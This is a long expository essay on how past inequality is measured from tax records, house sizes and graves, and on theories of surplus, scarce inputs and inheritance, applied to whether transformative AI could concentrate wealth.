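# What the deep history of surplus and inequality suggests about wealth concentration from transformative AI

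## Surplus, wealth and how past inequality is measured

Researchers of long-run inequality study how unevenly past societies divided what they produced and owned, and why. Lately, their work has also become useful for considering whether inequality must follow if artificial intelligence (AI) multiplies economic output and only a few people own it.

Modern statistics on income and wealth go back only a couple of centuries and cover a narrow range of societies, which archaeology widens. Bowles and Fochesato (2024) point out in *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality* that people in the more distant past lived with and without formal rulers, enslaved workers and draught animals, so researchers can study the effects of far more radical changes. In the Santa Fe Institute's *How a 5,000-year-old technology, politics, and culture led to modern wealth inequality*, the economist Samuel Bowles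 calls the ox and plough a "Neolithic robot" that displaced labour and enriched its owners. Whether AI does the same is, in his view, a political question that depends on whether economic elites can further concentrate their power and their ownership of the technology. How far such a comparison can be trusted depends first on what researchers have been able to measure.

### Basic terms

Subsistence is the least that a population needs to stay alive and reproduce, and surplus is whatever it produces beyond that. Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson (2011), in *Pre-Industrial Inequality*, imagine a society of 100 people who need 10 units of income each. If total income is 1,050 units, subsistence takes 1,000 and the surplus is 50. For real societies, the paper uses a deliberately low subsistence level of $300 per person per year, in 1990 dollars adjusted for purchasing power. The economic historian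 Angus Maddison used $400.

Wealth is what a household owns at a given moment, such as a field and oxen, while income is what it receives over a period, such as a year's harvest. Most research on the distant past concerns material wealth, meaning things an owner can hand over, such as land, livestock, tools and stored food. Anthropologists also speak of embodied wealth (strength, skill, health) and relational wealth (a place in a network of people who owe one another help).

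The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all have the same, to 1, when one holder has everything. Crema, Fochesato and colleagues (2025), in *Toward multiscalar measures of inequality in archaeology*, define it as the average absolute difference between all pairs, divided by the mean and then halved. In a village of five households with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 hectares of land, the mean holding is 4 hectares. Comparing every household with every household, itself included, gives 25 differences that add up to 80, an average of 3.2. Dividing by the mean gives 0.8, and halving that gives a Gini of 0.40. If one household owned all 20 hectares, the Gini would be 0.80, and this maximum rises towards 1 as the number of households grows.

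Very different societies can have the same Gini coefficient. If two of the five households owned nothing and the other three split the 20 hectares equally, the Gini would again be 0.40, even though this village would have a landless class rather than a dominant landowner.

The labour share is the part of national income paid to people for their work. The rest is the capital share, which goes to owners of capital. In a country that earns 100 and pays 60 of it for work, the labour share is 60 per cent. Transformative AI means AI that can do all or nearly all economically valuable work, with very large effects on output. Such systems could together run a farm, a factory and a law office without staff, for example. If they took over every job in the example country, the 60 previously paid for work could go to the owners of the AI, to customers through lower prices, or to the public through taxes.

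### Social tables and tax records

Household income surveys are modern, so for earlier periods economic historians rely heavily on social tables, which list the classes of a society with the number of people in each and their average income. The best known is Gregory King's table for England and Wales in 1688, which has 31 classes, from vagrants, paupers and cottagers up to the temporal lords. Milanovic and colleagues used social tables for 18 of their 28 pre-industrial societies, which range from the Roman Empire in the year 14 to India in 1947. For the other ten they used occupational censuses, tax data and an expenditure survey.

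Researchers calculate a Gini from a social table by treating everyone in a class as if they earned that class's average income. This ignores differences within each class, so the result is a lower bound. Milanovic and colleagues therefore also compute a higher figure, which allows as much inequality within classes as the averages permit, provided that nobody in a lower class earns more than anybody in a higher one. For England and Wales in 1688 the two figures are 0.449 and 0.450. For Mughal India in 1750 they are 0.385 and 0.489, a gap wide enough to change its place in a ranking.

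Neither figure accounts for overlap between classes, such as a prosperous artisan who earned more than a poor nobleman. Milanovic and colleagues think this overlap was small, because they expect compilers to have used few classes only where the divisions were stark. Green (2023), in *Estimating historical inequality from social tables*, provides some support for their trust in the compilers. Across 108 tables spanning more than a thousand years, neither the number of classes nor the size of the top class had a systematic effect on the estimates. Combining the poorest groups matters more, because it can lower the Gini even when their incomes differ only slightly.

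Tax surveys and probate records (inventories of dead people's property that courts used to settle estates) record wealth by household or individual. In 1427 the tax authorities of Florence surveyed the wealth of every household. In *Accounting for uncertainty and bias in archaeological and historical evidence*, Fochesato and Bowles (2026) repeatedly drew random samples of 70 from 7,997 of those households. The sample Ginis averaged 98 per cent of the true Gini, and 95 per cent of them fell between 83 and 120 per cent of it. A small sample is therefore tolerable if it is random, but most old records are not random samples, because assessors had little reason to list people with nothing to tax and the poor seldom left an estate worth an inventory.

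### Houses, stores and graves

For societies without written records, the most plentiful evidence of inequality comes from the floor plans of houses. Kohler, Bogaard and Ortman (2025), in *Introducing the Special Feature on housing differences and inequality*, describe a database of about 53,000 residential buildings from some 4,000 settlements. For each settlement with at least five measured residences, the project's researchers calculate a Gini coefficient from the total area of each residence, including storage. They compare houses from the same place and period, so that climate, materials and building customs affect all of them alike. A house may be large because its occupants had better fields, because more people lived and worked there, or because one of them held a ceremonial office. The measure treats all these advantages the same way, so researchers can use it across very different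 societies but can't tell from it which advantage a household had.

Inequality estimates from house sizes are close to those from written evidence. Inscriptions from Hellenistic Delos imply a wealth Gini of 0.51, compared with 0.54 from the houses. For the Aztec capital Tenochtitlan, Spanish colonial documents imply an income Gini of 0.8, compared with 0.75 from the houses. But Kohler and colleagues treat house-size Ginis as a minimum for wealth inequality. *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality* (Ortman and colleagues, 2025) found, by comparison with modern property data, that floor area in pre-industrial societies follows income more closely than accumulated wealth. Researchers disagree about whether house sizes are misleading in more serious ways.

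Storage space is a closer measure of wealth than house size. A rich family soon has all the living space it wants but can keep filling granaries, so storage areas are more unequal than living areas. Fochesato and Bowles use storage as their benchmark and raise Ginis based on house size by 52 per cent on average to match it. That correction is very uncertain and could plausibly range from an 18 per cent cut to more than a doubling. The housing project also has storage data for only 411 settlement samples, compared with 1,176 for houses.

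Grave goods usually overstate inequality. Kerig and colleagues (2025), in *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions*, note that mourners sometimes furnish a grave to display rank, real or supposed, whereas a house has to meet a household's practical needs for years. At Khafajah in southern Mesopotamia, between 2900 and 2300 BCE, the Gini was 0.779 for grave goods and 0.540 for storage. Graves also hold individuals rather than households, so Fochesato and Bowles match men and women into hypothetical couples, which lowers the Gini by about 9 per cent. For Çatalhöyük, a large Neolithic settlement in Turkey, *But some were more equal than others* (2024) excludes from its comparison grave goods that people might not have placed there on purpose.

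### What the sources leave out

Leaving out people without property causes the largest known error. Among 498 burials of fishing people on the Columbia Plateau in North America, 30 per cent contained no grave wealth. The Gini is 0.622 with these burials and 0.457 without them. Fochesato and Bowles show that a researcher who knows the size of the missing group can correct the error. If z is the fraction of the population with nothing and G is the Gini among everyone else, the full Gini is z + (1 − z)G. Adding five landless households to the five landed ones in the village above raises its Gini from 0.40 to 0.70, even though the landed households own the same land as before. But z is hard to estimate, and for the Roman Empire it is both large and very uncertain.

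Ownership of several houses is harder to correct for, because a landlord's properties, once excavated, look like the homes of separate families. In Edinburgh in 1860, an extreme case, tenants occupied 87 per cent of private housing, so floor area there would reflect what tenants could afford but not their landlords' wealth. Kohler and colleagues think tenants probably also lived in some of the Roman and medieval houses in their database.

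Social obligations leave even fainter traces. Bowles and Fochesato report that in five small-scale farming populations studied by anthropologists, people outside the immediate family ate more than a third of the food a family produced or acquired. Herders often keep some of their animals with other people so that a single theft or disease outbreak cannot ruin them. A household that many others owed favors or goods could be secure and influential while owning little that an archaeologist could find. On a scale from 0 to 1, ethnographic estimates of the importance of material wealth are 0.15 for hunter-gatherers and 0.59 for settled agriculturalists. A low Gini for material wealth therefore reflects less of what made one person better off than another among foragers than it would among farmers.

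Most prehistoric Ginis describe a single settlement. Crema and colleagues give the example of a region where the houses within each village are identical, but some villages have much larger houses than others. Each village would have a Gini of 0, but the region could still be very unequal. In 42 of the 58 regional groups they examined, the regional Gini exceeded the average settlement Gini by more than chance would explain. The gap can be small. Six late prehistoric burial sites on the Columbia Plateau have an average Gini of 0.607, and pooling them gives a Gini of 0.642.

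Fochesato and Bowles corrected 431 estimates for five such problems and reported the results as ranges: small samples, missing poor people, different assets, individual instead of household data, and differences of scale. For Mesopotamia under the Akkadian empire, the correction lowers a raw Gini of 0.802, based on 206 graves, to 0.700, and the true value probably lies between 0.51 and 0.88. In *Inequality in the Past*, Costa concludes that the data are too imprecise to distinguish 0.70 from 0.75. Small differences between two ancient sites therefore deserve little attention. The broad history of inequality is based on large differences between the averages of many sites, which deserve more attention.

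### From foragers to industry

The longest such outline covers western Eurasia (Europe, the Mediterranean lands and Mesopotamia). The averages below come from Bowles and Fochesato, who adjusted them for the missing poor and for differences between kinds of asset. Their categories overlap in time. Hoe and plough economies, for example, coexisted for at least a thousand years.

| Type of society | Approximate start in western Eurasia | Mean wealth Gini | Estimates |
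|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherers | Before farming | 0.307 | 4 |
| Hoe farmers without a state | 9700 BCE | 0.355 | 90 |
| Plough farmers and similar economies without a state | 5000 BCE | 0.577 | 16 |
| Early proto-states | 4000 BCE | 0.706 | 45 |
| Slave states | 300 BCE | 0.787 | 22 |

Foragers were not always equal. At Sungir in Russia, mourners buried two children with lavish goods about 24,000 years ago. But such cases appear to have been rare and short-lived, and farming did not immediately make them common. The difference between the hunter-gatherer and hoe-farming averages is small enough to be due to chance, especially with only four forager estimates. Kohler and colleagues report no meaningful worldwide rise in house-size inequality during roughly the first 1,500 years after people began to grow domesticated plants.

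The larger step came several thousand years later, with the ox-drawn plough. Hoe farming was mostly labour-limited, meaning that output depended mainly on how much work people could do. Plough farming was land-limited. This term also covers economies limited by other material wealth that people can own and inherit, such as the salt works of prehistoric Bulgaria. Proto-states then formed in Mesopotamia, with palaces, officials and hereditary elites. In the Roman Empire, where enslaved people did much of the work, the average Gini reached 0.832.

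For societies with states but without slavery as a major part of production, 182 estimates from 300 BCE to 2000 CE average 0.695, close to the level of the early proto-states. This period includes the Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain in the late eighteenth century and reached much of the world only in the twentieth. An average over 2,300 years can hide long rises and falls.

### Competing explanations

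Scholars explain this sequence in different ways. Friedrich Engels and Lewis Henry Morgan traced high inequality to the surplus that farming made possible. Milanovic and colleagues formalise this idea with the inequality ceiling, the greatest inequality a society can sustain while everyone still subsists, which rises with the surplus. A rival explanation is that inequality depends on which resource is scarcest. Under this explanation, inequality stays low where output depends on labour, which everyone has, and rises where output depends on land or other wealth that families can accumulate and pass on. Other scholars argue that government and custom matter most, because rulers, laws and shared norms determine whether differences in wealth arise and whether they last. Bowles and Fochesato combine several of these causes.

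Some economists expect AI to replace human labour so completely that nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, and inequality rises unless governments redistribute. Others expect workers to keep a substantial share of what the economy produces, either because some human work will remain scarce and valuable or because capital will earn less and less as it becomes abundant.

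## The view that surplus sets the ceiling on inequality

If farmers grow only enough to feed themselves, nobody else can live off their work for long. Engels built a history of class on this point in *Origins of the Family, Private Property, and the State* (1884). In his account, better herding, farming and crafts allowed a worker to produce more than his own upkeep, which made extra workers worth having. Victors in war got these workers by enslaving their prisoners. Society split into masters and slaves and later, as crafts separated from farming and families took over common land, into rich and poor. Engels admitted that he did not know how or when herds had passed from the tribe to the heads of families. This gap matters because a larger herd would have made the whole tribe richer if it had stayed in common ownership.

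In *The Urban Revolution*, the archaeologist Childe (1950) described when surpluses became large enough to support a ruling class. Farming let households produce more food each year than they needed, but at first the extra was too small to support people who grew nothing, and even chiefs had to hunt, fish or garden. About 5,000 years ago, irrigated fields along the Nile, the Tigris and Euphrates, and the Indus began to yield enough for full-time craftsmen, merchants, officials and priests. Farmers gave their small surpluses as a tithe or tax to a god or a divine king. The priests, commanders and officials around the temple or court took a large share and became a ruling class. On this account, high inequality came long after the first farms because the surplus took thousands of years to grow.

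### Deriving the ceiling

Engels and Childe explained how a surplus made a ruling class possible, but not how much inequality a surplus of a given size allows. Milanovic and colleagues worked this out by imagining the most unequal society that could last, in which a small elite takes everything above subsistence and everyone else has just enough to survive.

Let s stand for subsistence income, α for average income as a multiple of s, and ε for the elite's share of the population. The surplus per head of the whole population is then (α − 1)s. Only the elite receives it, so each member of the elite has (α − 1)s/ε more than each person outside. When a society has two classes, with equal incomes inside each, the Gini is the income gap between the classes, times the population share of each class, divided by average income:

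G* = [(α − 1)s/ε] × ε × (1 − ε) ÷ αs

Both s and the first ε cancel, which leaves

G* = ((α − 1)/α)(1 − ε)

The first factor is the surplus as a share of total income. The second is the share of the population outside the elite. When the elite is tiny, this share is close to 1, so the ceiling is close to 1 − 1/α, which is zero when average income equals subsistence and 0.5 when average income is twice subsistence.

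In the imaginary society of 100 people who each need 10 units, a total income of 1,050 makes α equal to 1.05. One ruler can take 60 units and leave the other 99 people with 10 each. The Gini is then only 0.047, although the ruler has six times as much as anyone else. If total income rises to 2,000, the ruler can take 1,010 and the Gini reaches 0.495. Any transfer from the ruler to a subject would lower the Gini.

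This ceiling applies to income, not wealth. People can survive on wages or rations without owning anything, so even a poor society can have a very high wealth Gini. The Roman Empire had an average wealth Gini of 0.832, while Milanovic and colleagues put its income Gini at 0.394 for the year 14.

### The 28 pre-industrial societies

To find each society's ceiling, Milanovic and colleagues divided its average income by their subsistence level of $300, which gave ratios from about 1.5 to 6.8. They then divided the actual Gini by the ceiling to get the extraction ratio, the share of the maximum possible inequality that actually existed. The table gives some of their figures, with two modern countries for comparison.

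| Society | Average income as a multiple of subsistence | Ceiling | Actual Gini | Extraction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1290 | 2.1 | 0.53 | 0.367 | 69% |
| England and Wales, 1688 | 4.7 | 0.79 | 0.450 | 57% |
| England and Wales, 1759 | 5.9 | 0.83 | 0.459 | 55% |
| England and Wales, 1801 | 6.7 | 0.85 | 0.515 | 61% |
| Holland, 1732 | 6.8 | 0.85 | 0.611 | 72% |
| Mughal India, 1750 | 1.8 | 0.43 | 0.489 | 113% |
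| New Spain, about 1790 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.635 | 106% |
| Java, 1924 | 3.0 | 0.67 | 0.321 | 48% |
| United States, 2000 | 77.7 | 0.99 | 0.399 | 40% |
| Sweden, 2000 | 52.2 | 0.98 | 0.273 | 28% |

Across all 28 societies, the Gini ranged from 0.245 in China in 1880 to 0.637 in Chile in 1861. The median extraction ratio was 75.5 per cent, so inequality in the typical society was about three-quarters of the maximum possible. The same economists' earlier VoxEU column, which covered only 14 societies, reported a median of 94 per cent. Inequality was as high as it could possibly have been in a handful of the 28 societies, although Our World in Data's *How unequal were pre-industrial societies?* describes many of them this way.

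Four societies, all of which Milanovic and colleagues count as colonies, reached or passed their ceilings: Mughal India, New Spain (colonial Mexico and neighbouring territories), Kenya in 1927 and the Maghreb in 1880. A ratio above 100 per cent should be impossible to sustain. People can live below subsistence for a time by borrowing or selling what they own, and in Mughal India and New Spain some may have died of hunger or exhaustion. But measurement error could also explain the excess. Mughal India's ratio of 113 per cent uses the higher of its two Gini estimates, and the lower one, 0.385, would give about 89 per cent. Colonial rule did not always lead to high extraction, since Java had the lowest ratio of all.

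As England grew richer between 1290 and 1759, its Gini rose from 0.367 to 0.459, but the ceiling rose faster, so the extraction ratio fell from 69 to 55 per cent. By 1801, early in the Industrial Revolution, inequality had grown faster than the ceiling and the ratio had risen to 61 per cent. Holland's ratio fell from 76 per cent in 1561 to 72 per cent in 1732 and 68 per cent in 1808. The last fall came during the Napoleonic wars, when average income shrank and inequality shrank even more.

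Modern countries differ from these societies much more in their extraction ratios than in their Ginis. The average Gini is 0.411 for the countries that now occupy roughly the same territories, compared with 0.457 for the pre-industrial societies, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Their average extraction ratio is 44 per cent, compared with 76.8 per cent. Much of this contrast follows arithmetically from higher average incomes. If a country's Gini stays at 0.40 while its average income goes from 2 to 100 times subsistence, its extraction ratio falls from 80 to about 40 per cent. A lower ratio therefore doesn't prove that anyone has restrained the elite, but it does mean that the elite has not taken the larger share of income that growth made possible.

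### Later estimates

Irarrázaval (2026), in *How Much Can Elites Extract?*, applies the same reasoning to the share of income that goes to the richest 1 per cent. This share is 16 to 17 per cent in both poor and rich countries, but subsistence takes up about 50 per cent of national income in poor countries and 4 per cent in rich ones. A top share of 16 per cent therefore amounts to about 31 per cent of the surplus left after subsistence in a poor country and 17 per cent in a rich one.

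The slave economies of the Caribbean are the closest historical match to the society the formula describes. Irarrázaval finds that elites held practically all income above subsistence in Jamaica in 1774 and Haiti in 1780, where enslaved people made up more than 90 per cent of the population. The Haitian estimate is not fully independent of the Jamaican one, because it uses the relation between the top 10 per cent and the top 1 per cent from Jamaica. The United States in 1774 and Australia in 1870, where settlers could claim new land, were among the societies furthest below their ceilings.

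Worldwide, the top 1 per cent received an average of about 18 per cent of national income in both 1820 and 2022, with a dip in the mid-twentieth century. Over the same period, the top 1 per cent's share of the surplus fell from 40 to 21 per cent. Irarrázaval regards this fall as an escape from extraction, which he associates with democracy, labour rights and the end of colonial rule. But the group's share of total income was about the same at both dates, so its share of the surplus fell because the surplus grew. Elites could in principle have taken far more of this much larger income, but they kept the same proportion as before.

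Alfani, Bolla and Scheidel (2025), in *A comparison of income inequality in the Roman and Chinese Han empires*, built separate social tables for the regions of each empire and combined them. They had to infer much of the regional income data from the size of the urban population for Rome and from population density for Han China. They also compared both empires with an existing estimate for the Aztecs.

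| Empire | Average income (1990 dollars) | Gini | Extraction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman, about 165 CE | $900 | 0.46 | 69% |
| Han, about 2 CE | $750 | 0.48 | 80% |
| Aztec, about 1492 | $690 | 0.50 | 89% |

Among the three empires, the richer the empire, the higher its ceiling and the lower its inequality. The Ginis differ too little to be strong evidence, but they give no sign that a larger surplus raised inequality. Alfani and colleagues attribute the gap between Rome and Han China mainly to policy. Han rulers forcibly moved wealthy provincial families to the capital region at least six times, while Rome shared power with provincial elites and paid hundreds of thousands of soldiers, many of them in poorer frontier provinces.

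### The ceiling at modern incomes

The ceiling equals 1 − 1/α, where α is average income as a multiple of subsistence, so it rises steeply at first and then flattens. It is 0.50 at twice subsistence, 0.90 at ten times, 0.99 at a hundred times and 0.999 at a thousand times. The United States in 2000, with an average income almost 78 times subsistence, had a ceiling of 0.987. If AI multiplied output per person by ten, the ceiling would rise only to 0.9987. A larger surplus does allow greater inequality, but in rich countries the ceiling was nearly at its maximum before AI, so a higher ceiling could explain little of any further rise in inequality there.

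Growth still increases the amount a small elite could take. With subsistence at $300 a year, the surplus per person is $2,700 when average income is ten times subsistence, $29,700 at a hundred times and $299,700 at a thousand times. Growth also reduces the share of total income needed to keep everyone far above subsistence. Suppose output per person grew tenfold from the American level of 2000 and a tiny elite took nine-tenths of all income. The Gini would be about 0.90, but if everyone else shared the remaining tenth equally, each person would have as much as the average American had in 2000. At high incomes, extreme inequality no longer requires most people to be poor, although the formula still allows it.

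The extraction ratio is the Gini divided by its ceiling, so when the ceiling is close to 1, the two are nearly equal. The VoxEU column notes that as average income rises further above subsistence, changes in the ratio increasingly reflect changes in the Gini. An American ratio of 40 per cent means that the surplus would have allowed more than twice the inequality that existed. A shortage of surplus therefore cannot explain why the Gini stayed near 0.4 when almost 0.99 was possible. The question for rich countries is which forces keep extraction so far below its limit and whether AI would weaken them, and the size of the surplus doesn't answer it.

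### Social minimums and revolt

Researchers have to choose the subsistence figure in the formula, and for poor societies the choice makes a large difference. The extraction ratios for the three ancient empires correspond to a bare physical minimum of about $300 a year. Alfani and colleagues also use a "social" minimum of $400, which covers more than physical needs. With that figure, the ratios would be about 83 per cent for Rome, 103 per cent for Han China and 119 per cent for the Aztecs, so two of the three would exceed their ceilings. Irarrázaval sets subsistence at $600 a year, in 2011 dollars, when he compares historical societies. For American states in 1935, he uses an emergency family budget from the time, which works out at $2,694 per person in Arkansas and $4,293 in California. These figures are four to seven times the one he uses for Jamaica in 1774 because they reflect prices,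 housing and what Americans of the 1930s considered a bare minimum, rather than a greater need for calories.

A defender of the ceiling can reply that the physical minimum still sets an outer limit on inequality, and that the exact subsistence figure hardly matters once average income is far above it. Doubling subsistence from $300 to $600 would lower the ceiling for the United States in 2000 only from 0.987 to 0.974.

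The reply fails if the minimum rises with income. *The inequality possibility frontier* (Milanovic 2013) extends the original model to allow for this. In the simplest case, if custom or law guaranteed everyone half of average income, the ceiling would stay at 0.50 however rich the country became, because the surplus above the minimum would always be half of total income. Such a minimum could limit inequality in a very rich economy, where the need to keep people fed no longer limits it, but only for as long as people could enforce it.

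Revolt may also limit how much an elite can extract before hunger does. Milanovic and colleagues accept this, and note that policing a population also costs money. The median extraction ratio of 75.5 per cent is compatible with such limits. There is also some direct evidence. The Aztec provinces that rebelled and joined the Spaniards were those under heavier extraction. In Han China, the reformer Wang Mang seized the throne in 9 CE and tried to redistribute land, but great landowners and their relatives in office blocked him, and peasant rebellions followed. Historians usually blame famines and floods for those rebellions. Alfani and colleagues argue that high extraction had left parts of the country less able to withstand such disasters, but they call their wider argument about inequality and the fall of empires speculative.

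Milanovic finds that civil conflicts since 1960 lasted longer and had higher casualty rates where the extraction ratio was higher. Using data on 18 Latin American countries from 1990 to 2013, Serrano and Benzaquén (2015) find more social conflict in those with high ratios. These links are hard to interpret, because a low average income raises the extraction ratio by construction, and poverty may cause conflict for other reasons.

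Irarrázaval treats revolt and population collapse as two parts of the same limit. In his account, elites usually helped people through famines and plagues to prevent unrest and keep a productive workforce. The second motive would weaken if machines did the work.

### Output that rulers can seize

Engels and Childe assumed that farmers first produced a surplus and that an elite then arose to take it. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021) reverse this order in *The Origin of the State*, arguing that elites arose where farmers grew food that was easy to confiscate, whether or not they produced a surplus.

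Two imaginary villages illustrate the argument. One grows more cassava than it needs. Farmers can dig up this root at any time of year, but it rots soon after harvest and is heavy to carry because it is mostly water. A tax collector would find little in store and could not take it far, so the surplus supports no distant ruler. The other village grows wheat and has no surplus. It must harvest within a few weeks and store the grain for the rest of the year, so a collector can cart some of it away. Taking the grain creates a surplus by causing hunger, which reduces the population. With fewer people on the same land, each farmer produces more, until the village can feed both itself and the collector.

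Mayshar and colleagues also doubt that better farming would have created a lasting surplus by itself. In pre-industrial societies, extra food tended to increase the population, and the additional people ate it. They cite earlier scholars on other ways a surplus could disappear. Pearson argued that cultural needs would expand to absorb it, and Sahlins argued that people might prefer to work less.

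To test the theory, the researchers used the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of more than 1,200 pre-industrial societies that grades political hierarchy on five levels, from independent communities to large states. Rulers might influence which crops people grow, so the researchers predicted each society's main crop from the local climate, by calculating how many more calories per hectare cereals could yield than roots and tubers. In their basic estimate, reliance on cereals raised hierarchy by more than one level, for example from a large chiefdom to a state. The effect was somewhat smaller when they controlled for many other factors. Land productivity had no significant effect once they controlled for crop type, and societies that grew roots or tubers were about as hierarchical as those that did not farm.

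A second test used the exchange of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. Crops such as maize, potatoes and cassava changed both how much food a region could grow and the advantage of cereals over roots. Across the territories of 159 present-day countries, hierarchy increased where the advantage of cereals grew, but not where the land only became more productive. In a summary of the research, Mayshar and colleagues call productive roots and tubers "a curse of plenty", because farmers who could rely on them escaped taxation but did not develop functioning states.

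The results count against the idea that abundance alone produces rulers, but they do not show how cereals had their effect. Societies may have needed leaders to manage common granaries, or stored grain may have encouraged trade that needed law and order. Land productivity and the advantage of cereals are closely correlated, at just under 0.8, so their effects are hard to separate. The evidence on taxes covers only 56 societies, and the main tests measure layers of political authority rather than income inequality.

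The ceiling still holds under this criticism, because nobody can take more surplus than exists, however it arose. But an elite may be able to take only part of the surplus. If it can seize only a tenth and producers share the rest equally, the highest possible Gini when average income is ten times subsistence is 0.09 instead of 0.90. A society with abundant output could then remain quite equal as long as the elite did not get most of that output.

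## The view that the scarcest resource decides

Bogaard, Fochesato and Bowles (2019) argue in *The Farming-Inequality Nexus* that inequality depends on which input limits production. If it is free human labour, differences between households stay small, because nobody has the strength of fifty people and parents cannot leave their working hours to their children. If it is land, oxen or a salt spring, one household can own many times as much as another and pass it on. That household can become rich without seizing anyone's harvest, because its neighbours need what it owns in order to produce. A large surplus therefore leads to lasting inequality only if somebody owns whatever makes the surplus possible, and the same would hold for AI.

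Scarcity here refers to a resource's value, not its quantity. An economy is labour-limited if an extra hour of work would add much more to output than an extra piece of land, and land-limited if the reverse is true. Farmers in western Eurasia grew the same wheat and barley in both kinds of economy, so the crop alone does not determine which kind a village had. A land-limited economy can also become labour-limited again. After the Black Death of 1348 killed much of Egypt's population, labour became scarce relative to land, and the irrigation works that had extended the farmland fell into decay.

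### How the plough made land scarce

Early farmers in western Eurasia worked small plots with hand tools, weeding and manuring them heavily. Manure can make one hectare yield as much as two or more, so land was in effect plentiful and extra labor was valuable. An ox team makes land scarcer relative to labor, because it lets a household prepare two to fifteen times as much land as it could with hoes, depending on soil, terrain and the quality of the animals.

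Bowles and Fochesato express the difference with a production function:

Q = B(m + T)^φ × (x + L)^(1 − φ)

Q is the harvest, T is land in hectares and L is labour. Manure, m, counts as the number of extra hectares it is worth, and the work of oxen, x, counts as the amount of human labour it replaces. B measures how productive the technique is, and φ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much the harvest depends on land. In the model, hoe farmers have no oxen and plough farmers use no manure. The value of an extra hectare relative to an extra unit of labour is

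[φ/(1 − φ)] × [(x + L)/(m + T)]

Suppose φ is 0.5, which makes the first factor 1, and a household has 2 units of labour. With hoes, 1 hectare and manure worth another hectare, the ratio of labour to land is 2/2, or 1. With 5 hectares and an ox team that does the work of 18 units of labour, it is 20/5, or 4. Land is now worth four times as much relative to labour, because the oxen have multiplied the available work by ten. Farming five times as much land would by itself have made a further hectare less valuable. Bowles and Fochesato think φ was also higher in plough farming, which would widen the gap.

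Only some households could make this change. A team required two trained animals and a yoke, and in early Mesopotamia the animals ate as much barley as the farmer set aside for seed. Historical evidence from the Mediterranean suggests that a team was worthwhile only on farms of five hectares or more. Even in Çatalhöyük, where wealth was spread fairly evenly among hoe farmers, the richest household had about three times the average, so a few families in such places probably had the means to start.

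Families with oxen then extended their advantage. An extra hectare was worth more to them than to a neighbour with a hoe, so both could gain from a deal over the neighbour's land. The neighbour might become a tenant or a hired hand, since a plough team could prepare more land than one family could harvest. As other wealthy families did the same, land became more expensive. Uncultivated land may have remained, but farmers needed plots within walking distance of the village. People without oxen therefore had little to fall back on, and Bowles and Fochesato doubt that their living standards rose as fast as output per worker. This account does not require force, although Bogaard, Fochesato and Bowles allow that some families may have acquired land that way. They call the sequence a conjecture, supported by studies of recent farmers who worked with oxen.

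Cattle had pulled ploughs long before inequality rose. A farmer who hitched an ageing milk cow to a plough could go on farming a small plot much as before. Inequality rose around the middle of the fourth millennium BCE, when specialised plough oxen began to work the large fields that fed Mesopotamian cities such as Tell Brak. On Bronze Age Crete, the palace at Knossos lent plough oxen to sharecroppers, according to the University of Oxford's *New analysis of archaeological data reveals how agriculture and governance have shaped wealth inequality*. The plough therefore had its full effect on inequality where a few owners controlled the animals, and in some places those owners were already powerful.

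### How rulers and slavery made inequality last

Before the plough spread, a few communities became unequal because somebody controlled a rare resource. At Provadia, near the Black Sea, people boiled brine into salt ingots from about 5400 BCE, traded them across the Balkans and built a three-metre wall around their settlement. The springs dried up towards the end of the fifth millennium BCE, and the site was empty for two thousand years. In Bronze Age Thailand, a group at Ban Non Wat controlled a trade route for copper, marble and shells, and buried its dead with exceptional wealth for about eight generations. The rich burials ended, probably because bronze became easier to get.

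Plough farming could spread to any region with suitable land, so its effects did not depend on one spring or trade route. Bowles and Fochesato nevertheless think the resulting inequality might also have been temporary if rulers had not protected it. Armed neighbours could attack a rich family's stores, house and animals, and early farming communities had customs that discouraged people from accumulating wealth. The first proto-states made such challenges less likely to succeed, even though rulers had no monopoly on force and a Sumerian ruler had to consult a council of elders.

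The same logic applies to labour under slavery. Free workers own their labour, but an enslaver can buy workers, accumulate them and leave them to heirs. Cotton and wet rice need so much work that they might support a labour-limited economy if the workers are free, but slavery turns the scarce input into property. What people can own thus depends on law and force as well as on technology. Bowles and Fochesato suggest that abolition may have turned the American South from a land-limited economy into a labour-limited one.

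In their example of how much this form of property matters, one owner has 10 units of land and 19 enslaved workers, and 10 free households have 1 unit of land each. If the enslaved people count as members of the population with no wealth, the Gini for land is 0.78. If each also counts as 1 unit of the owner's wealth, the Gini rises to 0.87. The estimates for the Roman Empire leave out the value of enslaved people, so they probably understate its inequality.

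### How wealth passes between generations

The theory depends on material wealth passing from parents to children more reliably than strength or friendships do. Monique Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues studied this across 21 populations in *Intergenerational Wealth Transmission and the Dynamics of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies* (2009). They asked ethnographers how much a household's wellbeing would change if it had 1 per cent more of one kind of wealth. For material wealth, the answers averaged 0.21 per cent among hoe farmers, close to the figure for foragers, but about 0.6 per cent among plough farmers and herders.

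They also compared parents with their grown children to estimate β, the average percentage by which children are richer when their parents are 1 per cent richer. For material wealth, β averaged 0.476 overall. It was 0.605 among plough farmers and herders and 0.089 among hoe farmers. The hoe-farming figure comes from only three populations and is so close to zero that there may be no transmission at all.

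Bowles and Fochesato put β into a model that economists first developed to study inheritance in modern societies. Wealth is in logarithms, so that equal differences stand for equal percentages:

w = βw′ + (1 − β)w̄ + λ

Here w is a person's wealth, w′ is the parents' wealth and w̄ is the average. The last term, λ, stands for luck that has nothing to do with the parents, such as a theft, a cattle disease or a run of good harvests. Each generation inherits part of the old inequality and adds new inequality through luck. If V is the variance of log wealth and S is the variance of the shocks, the next generation's variance is β²V + S. In the long run V stops changing, so V = β²V + S, which gives

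V = S/(1 − β²)

Inheritance multiplies the inequality that luck creates by a factor of 1/(1 − β²). The table gives this factor for four values of β. For the Gini column, wealth follows a log-normal distribution and the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.5 in every row.

| β | Multiplier | Long-run Gini | Expected wealth of children whose parents had twice the typical amount |
|---|---|---|---|
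| 0.089 (hoe farmers) | 1.01 | 0.28 | 1.06 times typical |
| 0.476 (average for small-scale societies) | 1.29 | 0.31 | 1.39 times typical |
| 0.605 (plough farmers and herders) | 1.58 | 0.34 | 1.52 times typical |
| 0.9 (hypothetical) | 5.26 | 0.58 | 1.87 times typical |

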